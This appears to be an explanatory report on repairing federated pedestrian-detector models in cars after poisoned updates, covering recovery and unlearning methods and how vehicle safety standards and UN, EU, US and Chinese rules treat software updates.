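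Sometimes there is no good version to go back to. In April 2026, a Waymo car detected flood water on a 40 mph road and slowed down but did not stop. An older release would not have helped because the affected software dated back to 2022. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that on the same day Waymo restricted where and when its 3,791 cars could drive, while it worked on a permanent fix. Waymo also restricted freeway driving after cars entered freeway construction zones that spring, and began updating the software in June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that by November, further incidents had led California to bar Waymo's cars from freeways, and Waymo had stopped using freeways nationwide.

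### Removing a bad contribution from training

When a manufacturer withdraws a federated model, it also has to repair the training. If a car sent a bad update in round 12 and the manufacturer withdraws the model produced in round 30, round 31 still starts from weights that the bad update affected.

Subtracting a bad update from the current model does not undo it, because later updates were computed from the model it had changed. Suppose a weight starts at 0.40, and in each round honest cars move it halfway to their best value of 0.60. Over three rounds it goes to 0.50, 0.55 and 0.575. If a bad update adds 0.20 in the first round, it goes to 0.70, 0.65 and 0.625. Subtracting 0.20 at the end gives 0.425, which is 0.15 away from 0.575, while the uncorrected weight is only 0.05 away. Honest training has removed most of the error in this example, but it may do much less against a backdoor, because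 honest images do not contain the trigger.

A safer remedy is to go back to a global model from before the bad update and train again without the car that sent it. Storing the models is easy, since 30 versions of the 228-megabyte YOLO detector that Cherukuri and colleagues tested take about 7 gigabytes. Choosing which version to restart from is harder, because the server doesn't know in which round an attack happened (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022, *FedRecover*). *Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) estimates how strongly each saved model depends on the malicious clients and restarts from the latest one whose dependence is below a set limit. This requires the manufacturer to have identified those clients.

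Federated unlearning tries to get the same result with less retraining. *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the goal as a model that behaves like one trained without the removed client. Such a model would still recognise stop signs, because other cars saw them too, but it might not recognise kangaroos if only the removed car had seen any. A manufacturer could use the same methods when a driver asks it to delete their data.

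Cao and colleagues' method, FedRecover, starts training again from a fresh model but estimates most of the honest cars' updates instead of asking for them:

$$\hat{g}_t^{\,i} = g_t^{\,i} + H_t^{\,i}(\hat{w}_t - w_t).$$

Here $g_t^{\,i}$ is the gradient that car $i$ sent in round $t$ of the original training, $w_t$ is the global model in that round, $\hat{w}_t$ is the model in the repaired run, and $H_t^{\,i}$ estimates how the gradient changes with the weights. In the example, the honest cars' second round started from 0.70, where their gradient was, say, 0.10. The repaired run has reached 0.50. If $H$ is 1, the estimated gradient is 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.10, so the weight rises towards 0.60 instead of falling. The cars still compute exact updates in the first and last rounds, at intervals in between, and whenever an estimate is suspiciously large.

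In one test on handwritten digits, 40 malicious clients had planted a backdoor that worked every time. FedRecover cut its success rate to 1%, the same as full retraining, and saved the clients 88% of the work on average. Recovery would be harder in a fleet, because the cars that took part may no longer be available to compute the exact updates the method needs.

The server also has to keep every car's update. With 1,000 cars in each of 500 rounds, the updates for the same 228-megabyte detector would take up 114 terabytes. *PrivEraserVerify* (2026) keeps only selected checkpoints and reports unlearning two to three times faster than retraining. *CULypso* (2026) cites a vehicle method that stores only the direction of each gradient. At one bit per weight, that would take up less than 4 terabytes. Privacy may be the bigger obstacle, since secure aggregation prevents the server from seeing the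 individual updates it would have to store.

These methods mostly assume that the client to forget is already known, but a false braking doesn't show which car's update caused it. *Initiating Removal from Operational Symptoms in Federated Vehicular Networks* (Ding, Huang and Duan, 2026) presents a method that starts from driving errors and reported symptoms. It estimates how much of each past contribution survives in the current model and scores all the contributions against the symptoms. On three driving datasets, it left 43 to 61% less harm than the best alternative in eight of nine settings, and the model's general performance stayed within 0.36 points of full retraining.

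An attacker still in the fleet can also interfere with the repair. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that keeps the "unlearned" model close to the poisoned one. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that current tests cannot reliably confirm that unlearning has worked. A manufacturer should therefore treat the repaired model as a new release candidate, and retrain from a version it trusts if it can.

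## What do safety standards and vehicle law require?

A carmaker has to test and justify a changed perception model, however it was trained. None of the standards and laws described here sets specific rules for federated learning. The ISO and UL standards are voluntary, though regulators and courts may use them as a measure of good practice. UN and European rules bind anyone who sells cars in Europe, and an authority there may have to approve an update before drivers receive it.

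### Faults, limited performance and AI

ISO 26262, the basic safety standard for vehicle electronics, covers hazards that arise from faults. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that these may be random hardware faults or systematic ones. A failed memory chip is a random hardware fault, and a programming mistake is a systematic one. When a model changes, engineers work out which parts of the system the change affects and repeat the safety work for those parts. This process should catch errors like the communication fault in Tesla's October 2021 release.

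A detector can also miss a pedestrian in fog even when every component works as designed. ISO 21448 covers such hazards. Engineers reduce the risk from known triggering conditions, such as low sun or an unusual coat, and search for unknown ones. Retraining a model can fix one weakness and introduce another, so engineers have to repeat much of the search.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, adapts both standards to AI. ISO issued it in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, a provisional form that lapses after some years unless ISO renews it or turns it into a full standard. Its contents list includes a clause on "re-training, re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment", so a retrained detector has to pass validation again before it returns to the cars. No heading in the list mentions federated or distributed training.

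The scope statement published by BSI, the British standards body, covers the trained model in the vehicle but excludes the development of AI elements outside it. A federated detector is in scope because it is deployed in the car. A separate model that runs only on the server, for instance to screen updates, is probably out of scope. Another clause calls for confidence in the software tools used for training, which presumably include the program that averages the updates.

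*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for starting too late. The specification assumes that someone has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. The paper argues that no one has done this for cars that drive themselves but may ask a person to take over. The conversion is also difficult for a pedestrian detector, because the number of missed detections a car can tolerate depends on its tracker, brakes and often its driver.

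### Requirements on training data

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, applies the process to a traffic-sign detector. Hawkins starts with an acceptable number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles and derives a requirement to detect stop signs in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. Hawkins then combines this requirement with limits on false detections and position errors into a single target, a mean average precision of at least 0.90 across specified ranges of rain, fog, glare and sign damage.

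A model could meet the 95% figure by detecting the same 19 of 20 signs in every frame and never detecting the twentieth. A requirement for pedestrians should therefore also limit how many people the model never detects.

Hawkins then sets requirements for the data. The images must resemble those from the target car's camera, the signs must exist on British roads, each box drawn around a sign must contain the whole sign, and each type of sign must have an equal number of examples. The data must also cover every viable combination of conditions. The example dataset has about 52,000 images from German roads. To meet the requirements, the developers remove signs that Britain does not use, train the people who draw the boxes and check a random sample of their work. They also merge rare wildlife signs into one class and add artificial rain. People who took no part in development then create a separate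 dataset for verification.

Most of these steps require someone to look at the training images, and so does the usual way to improve a model after release. In *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025) describe a loop in which engineers send errors from the road to annotators, retrain the model on the corrected data and install the updated version. They also want engineers to link every safety requirement to a measurable property of the dataset. If the video stays in the cars, annotators never receive the images.

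### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, was first published in 2020 and is organised around a safety case. The main claim might be that the car detects pedestrians early enough to stop. Engineers divide it into smaller claims about the camera, the detector and the brakes, and support each with tests or analysis.

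UL 4600 requires the manufacturer to justify its own pass mark for a detector rather than setting one. The manufacturer also has to have an independent assessor review the argument, and monitor measurements from the road that could prove a claim wrong. If the model changes, the manufacturer identifies the claims that relied on the old one and renews their evidence. The standard is for vehicles that drive without human supervision, so a maker of driver-assistance systems would follow it by choice.

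A safety case suits federated learning better than a fixed checklist does. The manufacturer can state that nobody has seen the training images and argue that the other evidence is enough, though an assessor can reject that argument. Some methods for writing safety cases would need extending. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) notes that AMLAS, a well-known method for machine learning, concentrates on the time before release, whereas a model that changes every quarter needs its argument renewed each time.

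ISO 24089, published in 2023, sets requirements for delivering software updates. These cover the company's processes, its servers, the update package and the installation in the vehicle, including checks that the software is compatible with each target car. They do not ensure that a detector delivered in an update performs well.

### UN rules on attacks and updates

A forum in Geneva under the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) writes the UN's vehicle rules. Under a 1958 agreement, member countries accept one another's approvals for the regulations they apply. Two of these regulations matter for every software update.

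UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to have a cybersecurity management system. They must identify and reduce threats to the vehicle, including those that come through their own servers, and monitor for new attacks after sale. The regulation's list of example threats includes tampering with software updates but not poisoned training. A manufacturer that trains models in customers' cars should still include poisoning in its analysis, because a false model update could affect vehicles through properly signed software. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca and colleagues, 2025) reports no known real poisoning incident involving vehicles, but it describes defence against backdoors as an open problem and proposes security audits designed for AI components.

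UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), in force since January 2021, requires the manufacturer to operate a certified software-update management system. For each update, the manufacturer must determine which vehicles it fits, whether it affects safety and whether it affects anything an authority has approved. According to RDW's *Software updates*, the Dutch authority checks compliance continuously and can change or withdraw a certificate early.

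If a wireless update fails or is interrupted, the car must return to the previous version or enter a safe state. This requirement does not cover a model that installs correctly but then fails to detect pedestrians. A manufacturer that wants to withdraw such a model quickly must build that ability voluntarily.

The regulation also uses an identification number for the software behind an approved system. According to the software company itemis, the manufacturer must be able to show at any time which versions a number stands for. This works well if every car receives the same release, but a car that kept changing its own driving model would soon have weights that aren't in any record.

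### Learning after sale

UN bodies have so far expected AI software to be frozen before use. UNECE's *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that in September 2022 the carmakers' representative agreed with the UN working party on automated vehicles that any new version of AI software relevant to vehicle approval needs approval before deployment. A representative of the UN's telecommunications agency said that developers would need to freeze and test such software first. The motoring federation FIA had taken a stricter position earlier, and a presentation by Krid (2021) listed self-learning functions in operation as not allowed.

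The forum adopted guidance in June 2024. As summarised in UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), an AI software update must not significantly modify certified functions unless certification resumes. The guidance also recommends validating AI systems before deployment. It is not a regulation, and deciding whether a modification is significant takes much judgement.

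Federated learning is compatible with this approach as long as each car keeps the copy it trains separate from the model it drives with. The rules on changed software then apply only when a release candidate replaces the driving model. A car that drove with the copy it had just trained would be using a version that nobody could have approved.

More detailed guidance is unfinished. A UN group on AI has compiled a catalogue of 23 risks, including data poisoning and training data that differ from what cars encounter on the road. The group acknowledges in one draft that current rules may need evaluation to deal with testing and updating AI, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulation. The group asked for until June 2027 to deliver its reference document, according to UNECE's *AI informal group status report to WP.29*.

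Authorities need this guidance because they lack a frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop AI, according to UNECE's summary of the proposal to set up the group. In a discussion recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, the British representative pointed out that several existing regulations, including the one on emergency braking, already require a functional safety assessment but don't specify how to assess AI. Carmakers, however, held in CLEPA and OICA's *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023) that the existing regulations still worked for machine learning as vehicles then used it.

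### The regulation on automated driving

The UN forum voted for the first worldwide rules on automated driving systems in June 2026, but draft Regulation 185, which would allow mutual recognition, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months, by the end of January 2027.

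The forum also approved the same requirements under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, Canada and China. That agreement does not provide for mutual recognition, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Its members have to write the rules into their own law. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China is preparing mandatory standards with more detailed requirements.

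The rules apply to systems that do the whole driving task, not to driver assistance. According to the summary of UNECE's *ADS* (2026), manufacturers must have a safety management system and a safety case, combine simulation, track tests and road tests, and monitor the vehicles after deployment. A new perception model would presumably require a revised safety case and new tests where the old evidence no longer applies. Further amendments are due by January 2029, which leaves time to add rules on how models learn.

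### European approval and the AI Act

Before a carmaker can sell a new type of car in the EU, a national authority has to approve it under *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018). Many of the technical requirements are UN regulations, which EU law adopts either as conditions for approval or as alternatives to its own rules (European Commission, 2025). Authorities can also retest cars already on the market. Fernández Llorca and colleagues note that newer rules for driver assistance and automation apply across a range of conditions without a fixed list of tests. This makes it harder to tune a detector to the dummy and track used in official tests.

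The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but most of its requirements for high-risk AI do not apply to cars directly. The European Commission must take them into account when it writes further type-approval rules for AI safety components. Fernández Llorca and colleagues find it intuitive to count the AI in every layer of an autonomous vehicle as a safety component, but they want the EU to define this clearly.

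The Act's data requirements would be difficult to meet with federated learning. Training data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. If future vehicle rules copied this wording, a manufacturer would have to show that images that never left its customers' cars met these standards. The Act also requires measures against data poisoning and against feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence what it learns next, as happens when cars train on their own detector's labels.

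### The United States and China

In the United States, the manufacturer certifies that a car meets the federal safety standards, and no authority approves it before sale. The regulator, NHTSA, can investigate and order a recall afterwards. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it within five working days and repair it free of charge. A wireless software fix counts as a recall, as in the Tesla and Waymo cases.

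An American carmaker can install a new detector every quarter without prior approval. It may not knowingly disable equipment that a federal standard requires, and it is responsible if the detector proves defective. Not needing approval speeds up repairs, but the first independent examination of an update may come after a crash.

A joint notice on connected cars, issued by China's industry ministry and market regulator in February 2025, requires manufacturers to file wireless updates with the ministry before sending them. If an update changes technical parameters that the ministry has approved, the manufacturer has to amend the approval first. The notice also forbids using updates to conceal defects. A mandatory Chinese standard for vehicle software updates has applied to new types of car since January 2026. A quarterly update to a driver-assistance detector would need at least a filing, whether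 or not the training was federated.

### A quarterly update to a pedestrian detector

Suppose a European carmaker trains a pedestrian detector in its customers' cars and wants to release a new version every three months. The detector is part of the automatic emergency braking system, and the driver remains responsible for the car. The company would assemble roughly this evidence:

1. A version record identifies the weights, the software around them, the hardware they fit and the training rounds that produced them.
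2. An impact analysis lists every function that uses the detector and every approval that depends on those functions.
3. Test results on the company's own labelled recordings compare the candidate with the installed model, by condition and case by case.
4. Simulation and track tests show how the whole car brakes, and include the pedestrian tests from the emergency-braking regulation.
5. A training report explains how the cars chose and labelled their images, which cars took part and how the server limited harmful updates.
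6. A security analysis covers the training software in the cars, the server and the delivery of the update.
7. A release plan names the target cars, the stages, the conditions for withdrawal and the information for drivers.
8. A revised safety case connects these documents and states what remains unknown.

Whether a manufacturer must seek approval for an update depends on what the update changes in the approved vehicle. The end of a training round does not by itself require the manufacturer to resubmit the whole file. Under EU law, the manufacturer must inform the authority of any change to the details on file. If only the documents change, the authority issues a revision. If the change requires new tests or alters the certificate, the approval needs an extension. A change too large for an extension needs a new approval.

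It is hard to say whether new weights alone count as such a change. Training alters nearly every weight a little, so the number of altered weights doesn't help to decide. The company could argue that the car still passes the emergency-braking tests and that nothing in its approval has changed. On the stricter view from the 2022 UN discussion, any new version of approval-relevant AI software needs approval before release. A detector that decides when the car brakes for people is clearly relevant to the approval, so the company should ask the authority before the first quarterly release. On the stricter view, quarterly releases for six types of car would require 24 approval decisions a year for this function alone.

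Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, pointed out that updates relevant to type approval involve national registration law as well as type-approval law when the car is already registered, and called for countries to harmonise their rules.

Passing the official tests would not settle the matter in any case. The current UN pedestrian tests for emergency braking take place in daylight. In November 2026, the responsible group agreed that night tests with pedestrians are a priority, with new rules planned for September 2028 and transition periods until 2030 or 2031, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Until then, a candidate that misses twice as many pedestrians at night as the installed model could still pass. (The US standard on emergency braking, issued in 2024, does include pedestrian tests in the dark, but its original deadline for most manufacturers was September 2029.)

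### Where unseen training data leaves a gap

The training report, fifth on the list, is the weakest item. The table applies the kinds of data requirement that Hawkins uses to the two federated learning arrangements.

| What the company has to show | Data centres as clients | Cars as clients |
|---|---|---|
| The images suit the target car | Local engineers can inspect them | The company knows the camera model but not whether the lens was dirty |
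| The labels are accurate | Local annotators can check a sample | Cars label their own images, usually without a check |
| Rare road users appear often enough | Local engineers can count them | Cars can report counts, but only of what their model detects |
| The data cover the required conditions | Engineers can find gaps and fill them | Cars can report time and weather, but nobody can confirm what the images show |
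| A failure has a traceable cause | Engineers can search the images | The company may at best identify a round or a group of cars |

When the clients are data centres, the gap is mainly organisational, and the carmaker has to give each local team the same labelling rules and the authority to report problems. Part of the evidence does not exist when the clients are cars.

Good results on independent recordings can make up for some of this, but they help least with rare objects and hidden triggers. The company could also ask some owners for permission to inspect a sample of their training images. By the 3/n rule for tests, finding no mistakes in 300 independently chosen labels would suggest an error rate below 1% among those owners' cars. Owners who agree may drive on different roads from those who refuse, so the result might not hold for the whole fleet.

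None of the standards specifies how much testing makes up for unseen training data. In September 2025, experts submitted proposals for guidance on assessing AI datasets for automated driving, according to the agenda in GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial intelligence in vehicles* (2025). Such guidance would be a suitable place to specify the amount of testing.

### Approving future changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a medical device together with a plan for changing its software later. Congress gave it explicit authority to do this in December 2022. The plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the manufacturer follows the plan, it can make those changes without a new application, but any other significant change still requires one.

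A plan for the pedestrian detector could allow new weights but keep the network's structure, the cameras, the list of object classes and the braking logic unchanged. It could require every candidate to match the originally approved model in each condition, by day and night, and limit the number of new errors. It could also set the release stages and the conditions for withdrawal. A new camera or driving function would fall outside the plan.

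Similarly, under the AI Act, changes to a high-risk system that continues to learn after sale do not count as substantial modifications if the provider defined them in advance and documented them in the first assessment. This rule is not among the requirements the Commission must take into account for cars, so vehicle law would need its own version.

The best argument for advance approval is that companies could repair weaknesses sooner. If a detector misses people with umbrellas, waiting three months for an extension leaves that weakness in every car in the meantime. The company would also have to set its pass marks before it knew the results, which makes a bad result harder to excuse later. The authority could examine the method thoroughly once instead of reading 24 similar files a year. UN Regulation 156 already does part of this by having authorities certify the manufacturer's process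 for judging updates.

The main argument against it is that a plan can only limit what the tests measure. A detector with a backdoor could meet every target in the plan, and so could one that fails in a situation nobody recorded. Case-by-case approval based on the same tests would miss both problems too, but an outside expert could notice something odd in the file before release. Authorities that lack a frame of reference for auditing AI development are also poorly placed to judge a plan covering years of future training.

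If the plan compares each update only with the version before it, small losses can add up. Suppose the detector misses 10% of pedestrians at night, and the plan lets each version miss up to half a percentage point more than the last. After eight quarterly updates, it could miss 14% and still comply with the plan. Comparing each candidate with the originally approved model prevents this. The company would also need new test recordings from time to time, because engineers who use the same ones every quarter gradually fit the model to them.

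Mutual recognition creates a political difficulty because if one country's authority accepted a permissive plan, other countries might have to admit every later version of the car's software. According to GlobalAutoRegs, several delegations have opposed automatic recognition of certificates for cybersecurity and update management systems. They would probably be at least as cautious about a plan for future AI models.

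Advance approval seems reasonable for a federation of data centres, where local engineers can inspect the training data and an authority can audit them. The case is weaker for training in customers' cars, because the plan would have to cover both future models and data that nobody has examined. An authority could begin with a plan of two or three updates, require a report on each, and extend the plan only if the results on the road matched the company's predictions.
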